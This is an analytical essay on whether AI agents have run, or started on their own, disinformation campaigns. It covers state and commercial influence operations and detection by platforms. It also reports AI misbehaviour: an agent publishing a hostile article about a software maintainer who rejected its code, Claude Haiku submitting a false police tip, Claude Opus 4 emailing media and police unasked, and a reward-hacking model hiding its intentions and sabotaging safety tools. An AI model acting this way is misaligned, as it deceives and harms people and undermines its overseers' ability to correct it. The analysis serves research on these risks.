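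The main sources were US officials who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to speak publicly. They may well have seen intercepted messages or seized servers that no company or academic can examine. They may also have had a reason to stress the danger of Chinese open-weight models, a disputed issue in US policy. Readers can't check either possibility. The report would be much easier to assess if the officials had released even one agent's instructions or a log of an agent opening an account.

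Kyle Crichton of CSET, the centre that tested GPT-3, said on the record that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user", and he expected agent-led campaigns to become more common. This is an informed view of what agents can do, but it doesn't confirm what happened in these four campaigns.

The officials found the Iranian campaign especially concerning, and it is also the one for which another detailed account exists.

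### The Iranian network as Meta described it

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on 27 August, three weeks before the Times report, includes a network from Iran that looks very similar:

| | Officials and researchers, in the Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Identities | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego, Atlanta and elsewhere |
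| Content | Popular memes and anti-Republican views | Memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians |
| Approach | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians |
| Who ran the accounts | AI agents | "Operators" |
| What AI did | Opened accounts and posted | Made some of the content |

These are probably the same network, judging mainly by the follower count, and the other details also fit. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* makes the same connection, since it describes the Iranian campaign as one Axios had already reported, and Axios had been writing about Meta's network.

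The two descriptions agree on almost everything except the use of agents. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so using hundreds of agents would be strange unless the campaign was much bigger on other platforms. Meta notes when other networks were active on other platforms but mentions no such activity for this one. In the same report, written after it had investigated these accounts, Meta said it had "not yet seen" hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale".

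These reports can be reconciled. "Operators" is Meta's usual word for whoever is behind a network, even a group whose accounts posted comments automatically, so it doesn't prove that a person typed anything. Meta sees what accounts do on its own platforms, where an agent using an ordinary browser might look much like a person. American intelligence agencies may have seen the computers controlling the accounts. The sentence about agents opening accounts also covers several campaigns together, and it may describe the Iranian one less accurately than the others.

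If Meta's description is complete, about 79,400 accounts followed meme pages that people ran with some help from AI. Those followers are evidence of what the campaign achieved, but until someone publishes more, they don't show what agents can achieve. Axios did not find the tactics especially novel. The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these attempts worked.

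If the officials are right, this would be the first delegated campaign with a substantial audience. Meta's version has better evidence, because a named company examined the accounts and described them publicly, but Meta was not trying to find out how autonomous the accounts were.

### IntelEye's thousand accounts

Much of what is known about the campaign run by IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO, comes from the company's own public statements. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave control of them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts about Israeli politics before the October election, some in favour of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. Sellek conceded they were not very successful.

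According to the officials, agents opened accounts by themselves and handled every stage, but in the campaign with the fullest public description, people bought the accounts. That campaign may be an exception among the four, but it shows why the claim that agents handled every stage needs to be checked for each campaign.

Sellek's other claim, that the model chose the topics and the texts without direct human involvement, would be more impressive if true. IO Factory told its agents which belief to change, so IntelEye's agents would have had more freedom if they picked their own subjects. The mixture of support and hostility towards Netanyahu fits a system looking for whatever got a reaction, but it fits other explanations equally well. Somebody might have told half the agents to support him and half to oppose him, to stir up an argument or to see which half did better. The agents' instructions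 would show whether this happened.

IntelEye says that it does not run influence campaigns and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. But according to ynet, a Meta spokesperson told the Times that this was apparently a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them.

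A security company could reasonably want to run such an experiment, but IntelEye put its agents among real voters before an election. The developer of CounterCloud, by contrast, kept its output behind a password, and the CSET researchers never tried their QAnon imitations on the public. Sellek said that, in hindsight, the company should have told the platforms. A company testing a product it hoped to sell might have acted in much the same way, so IntelEye's behaviour alone isn't enough to establish its motive. Publishing its method, with results that platforms could use to recognise such agents, would support the company's account.

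Meta's August report also describes an Israeli operation, but it was probably not IntelEye's. The Times of Israel attributes it to the second, unnamed company in the Times report, about which the Times appeared to have no independent information. The targets also differ, since IntelEye's agents argued about Israeli politics, while Meta lists audiences in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, the United States and three African countries.

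Meta judged that operation to be a business with several clients. It removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, many of them automated. The operators had connected an AI service to clusters of fake accounts. These accounts wrote comments suited to each post, which made the network's main pages look popular. The pages posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists, with different messages for different countries.

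Meta called this a shift from AI as a tool for making content to AI as infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post quoted Meta's phrase "minimal human intervention" about such systems but left out the next words, "per unit of output". Meta was describing how little human work each comment took, not how little human direction the campaign had.

### Does detection still work?

Meta judges that detection based on behaviour "remain[s] effective" against campaigns that use AI. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, tries to buy large numbers of advertisements, but Meta says its systems usually block them before anyone sees them.

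IntelEye's losses also suggest that CSET's advice to concentrate on accounts instead of text is still good. Neither Sellek nor Meta has explained exactly why nine in ten of the purchased accounts were useless, but if Meta's systems removed most of them, as its spokesperson said, the removals are an obvious possible cause. However, the supply of accounts is large. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they looked old enough to use.

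Meta's evidence covers only the networks Meta caught, so it can't show how many Meta missed. A network whose agents behaved convincingly enough would not appear in the report. Meta also doesn't always catch networks early. The Iranian accounts, for example, had many followers before Meta removed them.

Meta expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary. It predicts that the next phase will depend less on the quality of content than on scale and on how fast each side adapts. Anthropic has already seen fast adaptation in hacking, where a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. An influence operation could similarly try having agents replace suspended accounts with altered ones until the platform stopped detecting them. None of Anthropic's nine cases shows agents doing this on their own, although several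 operators had Claude help them design ways to avoid detection.

### How these campaigns do on the five tests

No campaign here passes the test on the **goal**. People had chosen the purpose in every case where investigators could read the instructions, and the officials in the Times report traced all four campaigns to a state or a company. In the IntelEye case, it is unclear whether anyone told the agents to mislead people or only to get replies. But the company had already given them accounts with false identities, so some of the deception started with the company regardless of the prompts.

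The Bangladeshi operation has the best evidence on the **claim**, because Anthropic could see Claude producing the invented stories on request. The officials said that agents posted falsehoods, but without an actual story and its history, a reader can't tell whether an agent made it up or found it. IntelEye's agents may have invented very little, because a comment for or against Netanyahu can be a plain opinion in which only the supposed author is fake.

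The Times report, if accurate, would add most to the evidence on the **chain of actions**. The agents it describes would have completed most of the chain on real platforms by opening accounts, filling them with content and coordinating their messages without anyone approving the steps. By its own description, IntelEye comes close to this, apart from buying the accounts. The Bangladeshi program also produced and queued material with little supervision, but a fixed schedule determined much of what an agent would have to decide.

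Follower counts alone don't show that disinformation spread. The Iranian network had an audience, but it is unclear whether agents built it, and IntelEye's agents had little success. The operation that spread furthest in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports was the Russian think tank, where people did nearly everything.

The evidence is weakest for **adjustment**. The for-hire service of 2025 had Claude respond to other people's posts, which shows it reacting to events but not necessarily to a campaign's results. In an operation aimed at Malaysia that Anthropic traced to a Turkish company, software counted the views and likes that fake accounts generated, but displayed them on a dashboard for people to use. Nobody has published a case from a real platform in which an agent saw a story fail and replaced it with a better one, as the agent in Eastmere did when readers laughed about the reservoir.

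IntelEye could supply much of the missing evidence. If its campaign was the research project that Sellek describes, the company should have the prompts, the agents' logs and a record of which accounts the platforms removed. An independent researcher with those files could check what the agents were told, whether they made anything up, and whether they changed their approach when people ignored them.

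## Have AI systems spread falsehoods that nobody asked for?

In every real campaign described so far, a person or an organisation wanted to mislead the audience. Even IntelEye's agents, which reportedly chose their own topics, posted under false identities that came with the accounts the company had bought. But AI systems also produce falsehoods that nobody requested, and some of these have reached a court, a police force and the press. Whether any of these falsehoods began an undirected campaign depends on why the system produced it.

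Falsehoods that nobody asked for have three likely causes. The first is error. The second is reward during training. If developers train a model on whatever wins approval or sales, and false statements win more, the model will produce more false statements. The third is an aim that the system formed itself, as when the filter company's agent in Eastmere spread a contamination scare to bring in bookings. Only the third can produce an undirected campaign, although a reward may lead a system to form such an aim.

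Errors are probably the most common of the three. In 2025 lawyers for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude to format a citation in a copyright case and gave it the correct link. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*, Claude got the journal, year and link right but made up the title and authors. A manual check missed the mistake, which ended up in an expert's testimony. Nobody gained from this, least of all Anthropic, so there is little reason to look for a motive.

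Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that developers have made models more accurate, partly by having them draw on relevant documents, but have not eliminated errors. One of its examples is *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. These errors can mislead many readers, but they are misinformation rather than disinformation, because no goal depended on anyone believing them.

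### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of a reward. They took two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained them to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source material. The training worked like this:

1. The model receives a real product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two sales pitches, speeches or posts based on it. It writes out some reasoning before each.
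2. Twenty simulated people read both texts, comment on them and choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all twenty, using a short biography for each. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers keep the text that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it, and discard the other.
4. They train the model to make the winning text more likely.

In a variant called text feedback, they also train the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. The two methods minimise these quantities, averaged over all the examples:

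L₁ = −log π(*m* | *a*)

L₂ = L₁ − Σ log π(*tᵢ* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)

Here *a* is the source material, *m* is the winning text with its reasoning, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two competing texts, *tᵢ* is the comment from audience member *i*, and π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. Neither formula contains a term for truth, so neither penalizes a false detail unless it puts the audience off.

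El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 products, candidates or articles that it had not seen in training. GPT-4o checked the texts for falsehoods. These are the results for text feedback:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the original | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
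| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows, but several increases were small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, and its flagged election speeches from 58 to 74. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. The increase in Qwen's social media posts, from 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. In the same setting, Llama became more popular and more accurate.

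The abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models. Only the social media figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, describe a single trained model. The "increase in sales" is also the amount by which one pitch's win rate against another exceeded 50%.

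The experiment counted a speech or post as disinformation if GPT-4o found a number in it that was not in the source. This narrow test missed lies without numbers and could flag a correct figure that came from elsewhere. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The change was careless and may have made the post more dramatic, but "at least 78" does not rule out 80. The check on sales pitches was broader, and caught one that described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material.

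The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. With this audience, Qwen's false social media posts rose by 77% instead of 189%, and disinformation in the election speeches did not change on average. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise invented facts. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the false details helped.

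The experiment provides good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to be truthful, but rather weak evidence that it usually will. It offers little evidence about campaigns, because each text stood alone and no model had to maintain a false story across several texts.

Rewards in training might also give a model something closer to an aim. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* summarises an Anthropic study from November 2025 on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly. An experimental model trained on coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either. This is more worrying than a few wrong numbers, but the model deceived its developers rather than the public.

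### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's October report. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described a murder and had a form for submitting information. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

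The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but according to Anthropic, they did not rule out submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says instead that the model was told to fill in forms without submitting them. UA.News may have merged two incidents, since the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped. Under either version of the instructions, nobody asked for a false witness statement.

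The tip was false, because a language model cannot have seen anyone in a street in Philadelphia, but it is less clear that the model was trying to deceive the police. UA.News reports that it left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not have got in touch. Someone who wanted detectives to follow a false lead would surely have invented a phone number. The model seems to have written what people typically enter in such a form and submitted it. Its task would have been complete whether or not anyone believed the tip.

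Anthropic says most of the incidents in its report involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This doesn't explain the tip well, since there seems to have been no restriction to work around. A simpler explanation is that the model treated a real form as an exercise. UA.News says that in several other cases the model submitted forms because it expected another confirmation page, which would be a similar mistake.

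The tip was meant for one recipient, and nothing followed it. It went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. The delay in finding it is more worrying. Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, even though the company was running the test itself and had access to the records. It told the police on 7 October. If the model had sent a false tip every day, the company might not have noticed any sooner.

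### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A much stronger candidate for undirected disinformation is an incident that Scott Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the task was for human contributors. By his account, the agent then searched for information about him and published an angry article that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition.

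The agent also posted a link to the article in the discussion of its code. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), it described all this as a "counterattack" and set out what amounts to a plan for a small campaign. It would watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and record future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement along with the agent's instructions. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and to champion free speech, but also not to be "an asshole".

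The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". After the article drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after publication.

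The published instructions don't mention attacking anyone. But the personality file could have encouraged it, and nobody has established who wrote all of that file. The agent could edit it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. If the operator wrote those lines, a person supplied some of the aggression, but if the agent wrote them, its aims had drifted while nobody was monitoring it.

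Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the activity records, which show the agent working at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, with the article appearing eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done all that by hand. But the operator could have ordered the attack in a single message, and the logs of the agent's conversations with the operator are not public.

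404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical, and said it was impossible to tell from the information online whether the agent had acted autonomously. The article appeared before the operator's statement, which makes autonomy more likely but comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny responsibility. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger, but whether the agent acted autonomously is the most important fact about the case for anyone who wants to know what agents do unasked.

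### What was false, and who believed it?

The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed its proposal because an AI had submitted it, but it made up his motive. According to Shambaugh, the project requires a human to be involved in any new code, and he had set this task aside so that newcomers could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

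Shambaugh also says the article presented "hallucinated details as truth". He told Weiss in an interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the untrue parts were "not materially defaming" and that he did not consider the article libellous. The details may therefore have been ordinary errors, while the damaging part was a hostile opinion about why he had acted. This makes the article a much less clear case of disinformation than the forged laboratory report in Eastmere.

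The agent's article did persuade some people. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the article. This was only a rough impression, and people who comment on such a story are an unusual group. The wider coverage is even less useful for measuring how far the agent's claims spread. The Wall Street Journal wrote about the case, and so did the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Malicious AI* (2026), but Schneier's post quoted Shambaugh's summary of the attack. The news that an AI had attacked a programmer spread worldwide, much further than the agent's claim that the maintainer was prejudiced.

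Another falsehood appeared in the coverage when Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He suspected that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot had made some up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. The error had put invented words into a national news outlet, which the agent's deliberate attack had not done. In a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, the reporter said he had been working with a fever and had made the error unintentionally. Axios reports that he lost his job over it.

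The attack is hard to explain as an error, and no known reward encouraged it. Shambaugh told Weiss that a model takes on a role and continues it consistently, and that the internet is full of people who lash out when someone rejects their work. On this view, the agent was playing the proud, combative programmer described in its personality file. This comes close to the system forming its own aim, but a person may have written much of that role.

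### Moltbook's strange posts

Moltbook seemed to offer far more dramatic evidence of agents acting on their own. Within days of the site's opening, its agents had discussed their own consciousness, founded a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread quickly on other networks.

Li traced six of these viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with accounts whose irregular posting times suggested that a person was prompting them. The first anti-human post came from an account with mixed timing. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" followed suggestions in the site's instructions. The origin of a supposed secret language was unclear. Across the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified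 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

The study depends heavily on timing, and its main check on that method is shaky. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Li argues that human-influenced accounts came back first, which would support the classification, but writes elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before their operators returned. Li also treats the sharp fall in anti-human posts after the shutdown, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, as a sign that people had been responsible for them. But interest in such posts could equally have faded, as it does with most online jokes.

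Li also cites evidence from others that doesn't depend on timing. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The famous posts are therefore useless as evidence of autonomy, even if agents wrote some of them unprompted.

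Most of the posts were not disinformation. Posts about a crab religion, for example, did not make factual claims that somebody wanted the public to accept. The clearest deception came from people who passed off their own posts as the work of machines.

Moltbook provides a little evidence about whether agents spread messages among themselves. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examines a chain message that asked agents to repeat it in their future posts. Seven accounts, which probably belonged to one person, produced most of the copies. A few other agents followed the request, but the researchers found no sign that the message spread further from them, and their copies stopped when the seven accounts' copies did. This suggests that filling a network with agents is not enough to make a rumour spread, though one failed chain message doesn't prove that agents can't spread one.

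### What developers' own tests have found

When AI companies test for deception that nobody requested, they mostly test whether a model deceives the people who work with it. Examples on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human colleague. These examples are evidence that models sometimes pursue aims against their instructions, but none involves telling the public a false story.

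One test in 2025 came closer to this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes scenarios where the model found its users doing something seriously wrong. When it could control a computer and had instructions to "take initiative", it sometimes sent bulk emails to the media and the police, though nobody had asked it to contact them (quoted in BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities*, 2025).

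The model reported what the scenario presented as true, so this was not disinformation. But Anthropic warned that the model could make mistakes if people gave it incomplete or misleading information. A person who planted false evidence could get an agent to make a public accusation without asking for one, and the agent's logs would contain no request for a lie.

Monitoring of a later model suggests that open dishonesty is rare. According to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million (0.0002%) of the model's outputs, and no strategic deception over long periods. These figures are reassuring, but they cover only the dishonesty that Anthropic detected, and a billion outputs could still include up to 2,000 dishonest ones.

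Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* also lists a small evaluation for pro-AI bias in news. The evaluation concerns what the public reads, but slanting an article falls short of inventing a story and promoting it.

### Does any case pass all five tests?

None of these cases passes all five tests:

| Test | *Moloch's Bargain* | Philadelphia tip | Attack on Shambaugh | Moltbook's viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
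| Goal | Researchers rewarded popularity; no sign of a separate aim to deceive | No sign that the model needed anyone to believe it | Possibly the agent's own, encouraged by its personality file | People probably prompted many of them |
| Claim | Invented numbers and product details | Invented sighting | Invented motive and some false details | Mostly not factual claims |
| Chain of actions | Single texts in a simulation | One form, with no approval | Unapproved, if the operator is truthful | Unclear |
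| Spread | Simulated audience | None | Some commenters believed it | Wide, largely through people's screenshots |
| Adjustment | Only through training | None | An apology, perhaps after the operator's rebuke | Not shown |

The attack on Shambaugh comes closest. If the operator's account is accurate, an agent with a harmless job decided by itself to damage Shambaugh's reputation, and strangers believed what it wrote. That would be good evidence that a campaign can begin without human direction. But the agent never carried out most of its plan. It published an apology within the same 59 hours, although it left the original article online, and Shambaugh knows of no other attacks. A sustained campaign would have needed new accusations when the first met resistance, and probably more than one source making them.

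The lack of a clearer case is only moderately reassuring, because an undirected campaign would be easy to mistake for something else. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, since the agent's website identified it as an AI and he knew enough about the technology to understand what he was dealing with. If the agent had used a human name, most readers would have taken the article for an ordinary quarrel between programmers.

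## Would it mark a jump in capability?

None of the incidents so far amounts to a campaign that an AI system both started and kept going by itself. Many people would take such a campaign as a sign that AI had suddenly become much more capable. They might mean that influence operations could now achieve far more, or that a model had gained a skill earlier models lacked. The usual argument for a jump concerns the first meaning, and it applies as much to campaigns that people delegate to AI as to undirected ones.

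### The argument for a jump

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Influence operations have depended on human labour, which limits how much they can publish, how fast they can adapt and how cheaply they can run.
2. A system that runs a whole campaign by itself doesn't need that labour.
3. Without the limit, campaigns can become much larger, more adaptable and more effective.
4. The first such system would therefore mark a jump in what influence operations can do.

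Schroeder and colleagues make the fullest version of this case in their paper on AI swarms in Science (January 2026). Their example of a human-run operation is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think it illustrates the limits of such operations on "cost, cadence, and iteration", though they don't blame the result entirely on technical shortcomings, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust.

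A shortage of labour also made operations easier to catch. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that traditional bot farms took a lot of work to run and that their repetitive posting helped researchers and platforms detect them.

A swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, would keep its identities and memories over time, vary its tone while pursuing a shared objective, and adapt to people's responses as they come in. It could map a social network to find receptive communities and then stay in them around the clock for months. It might also run "millions of micro-A/B tests", showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping whichever does best. Schroeder and colleagues seem to fear a false consensus most. People judge a view partly by how many others appear to hold it, so a crowd of apparently independent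 voices could persuade them even when evidence would not.

The paper argues that existing techniques could lead to swarms, but it reports no experiment with one. It calls the harms it describes "conditional claims that may materialize". Mako (2026), in *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, is less cautious and calls agents "a massive qualitative change", because they can work out for themselves how to reach an objective. But Mako also reports that only one in four of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools of any kind.

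### How much human work is left to remove?

Suppose the man in Eastmere has 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day, and he wants somebody to spend 30 seconds checking each post before it appears:

1,000 × 10 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours a day.

He would need ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts, every day of the week. At $15 an hour, they would cost $1,250 a day. At Lohn and Musser's 2021 estimate of about two cents for a short message, writing the posts would cost roughly $200. Even with GPT-3, checking the text would have cost about six times as much as producing it. This supports the premise that the need for human labor limits the size of a campaign, at least if the people running it insist on having every post read.

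The man doesn't need to have every post checked. Checking one in 20 would take a little over four hours a day, and checking one in 100 would take 50 minutes, which he could do himself. Checking one in 100 would already save more than 82 of the 83 hours a day needed to check every post, so a system that needed no checking would save him only another 50 minutes.

Most of the saving in labour therefore comes before a campaign is autonomous, when the operator trusts the model enough to stop reading most of its output. Trusting GPT-3 that much would have been rash, because Spitale and colleagues found that more than a fifth of its attempts at disinformation failed to produce any. The Bangladeshi operator who queued up hundreds of invented stories with little oversight evidently trusted a model that much.

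Checking posts is also only part of the work. Somebody still has to obtain accounts and replace the ones platforms remove, unless the agent can do that too.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

A campaign has many stages, and a system that is fairly good at each may still rarely finish. If there are ten stages, as in *IO Factory*, a system completes each with probability *p*, the stages are independent, and one failure ends the campaign, the chance of finishing is

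P(finish) = *p*¹⁰.

The table shows what happens as *p* rises. In the third column, the system notices every failure and retries the failed stage once, so each stage succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². In the last column, a person instead repairs each failure and lets the campaign continue.

| Reliability of each stage | Finishes with no help | Finishes with one retry per stage | Average number of repairs by a person |
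|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Increasing a system's success rate at each stage from 0.80 to 0.95 raises its chance of finishing a ten-stage campaign without help from about one in nine to three in five. An observer who looked only at finished campaigns would see almost none for years and then a sudden increase, even though the system had been improving steadily.

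Retrying helps even more. If a system has 0.80 reliability at each stage, allowing one retry per stage raises its chance of completing every stage from 11% to 66%, with no improvement in the model. However, the system has to detect its own failures, which is hard in an influence operation. A failed login produces an error message, but a story that readers find slightly ridiculous may just get no response. If the system detected only half of its failures, the 66% would fall to 28%.

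Researchers have had a similar argument about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, described abilities that were absent in smaller models, appeared in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump often came from the choice of measure. In arithmetic, for example, scores can jump suddenly on a test that accepts only fully correct answers. When they scored the same models by how close their answers came, the improvement was gradual.

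The same applies to the table, where the second column rises steeply while the last falls in proportion to the failures that remain. Which column matters depends on who is running the campaign. A state agency with staff on hand cares about the number of repairs, given in the last column, so it would see steady progress as a slowly shrinking workload. The second column matters more to the man who has gone on holiday, because he needs the campaign to finish without him.

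Nobody makes repairs in an undirected campaign, because nobody knows the campaign exists. The all-or-nothing measure is therefore the right one. If such campaigns suddenly appeared, the effect on the public would be a real and sudden change, even if the skills behind them had grown gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to infer that the model itself had changed suddenly.

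The calculation exaggerates the steepness, though. Some operations skip steps, and a badly done step often weakens a campaign without ending it. Failures also tend to cluster, since a model that misjudges its audience at the start will probably misjudge it later. An operator can also try again. If each attempt has an 11% chance of finishing, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance that at least one will finish, so cheap agents could cause trouble while they are still unreliable.

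### Is it the model or the scaffold?

A campaign that runs without people may succeed because of the software around the model. In IO Factory, for example, researchers wrote the phases and the conditions for moving between them. If a programmer has already decided what happens next, the model only has to fill in the text, and the result isn't a jump in the model's capability.

The retry column shows that a scaffold that detects failures and repeats the stage could multiply the completion rate by six with the same model. Researchers could fairly easily separate the scaffold's effect from the model's by running several generations of models in one scaffold, and then running the newest model without the phases and the list of permitted actions. If an old model finished almost as many campaigns as a new one in the full scaffold, the scaffold would deserve most of the credit.

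Eastmere's residents would face the same campaign whatever the answer, and whoever wrote the scaffold could easily copy it for the next operator. AI companies also include scaffolds when they assess what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, commits it to testing models with the best scaffolds available. The company treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may build a better scaffold later.

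The objection does change what people should watch for. If the capability depends mostly on scaffolds, the first convincing autonomous campaign may use a mediocre open-weight model and a clever program, and the release of a new frontier model would give little warning of it.

### A new skill or a new tendency?

Suppose two agents in the town of Eastmere run on the same model and tell the same lie about the water equally well. A man who wants the mayor to lose told one agent to turn the town against her, while a water filter company told the other only to get more bookings. The second case is much more alarming, but the two agents have shown almost exactly the same skills.

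An undirected campaign would therefore mainly reveal a model's propensity, meaning when it deceives without being asked. It would reveal little about how well the model can deceive, because delegated campaigns already show most of that capability. In simulations, models draft narratives, post, monitor the response and revise their plans, and on real platforms they have invented hundreds of false stories.

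An undirected campaign takes somewhat more skill than a delegated one. The filter company's agent has to realise that a false story would help, which the man's agent learned from its instructions. It also has to work with the accounts and permissions it was given for an honest job, and if the company checks its work, it must deceive the company. A delegated agent, by contrast, has an accomplice who buys it accounts and wants it to succeed.

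This objection is right that the event wouldn't be a jump in capability, but the event would be no less important. Today the number of disinformation campaigns depends on how many people want to deceive the public. If models sometimes started campaigns unasked, it would also depend on how many people use agents for any purpose. If businesses ran a million marketing agents and one in 100,000 started a campaign in a given year, there would be ten campaigns that year that nobody ordered. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test runs without a campaign, each covering a year of an agent's work.

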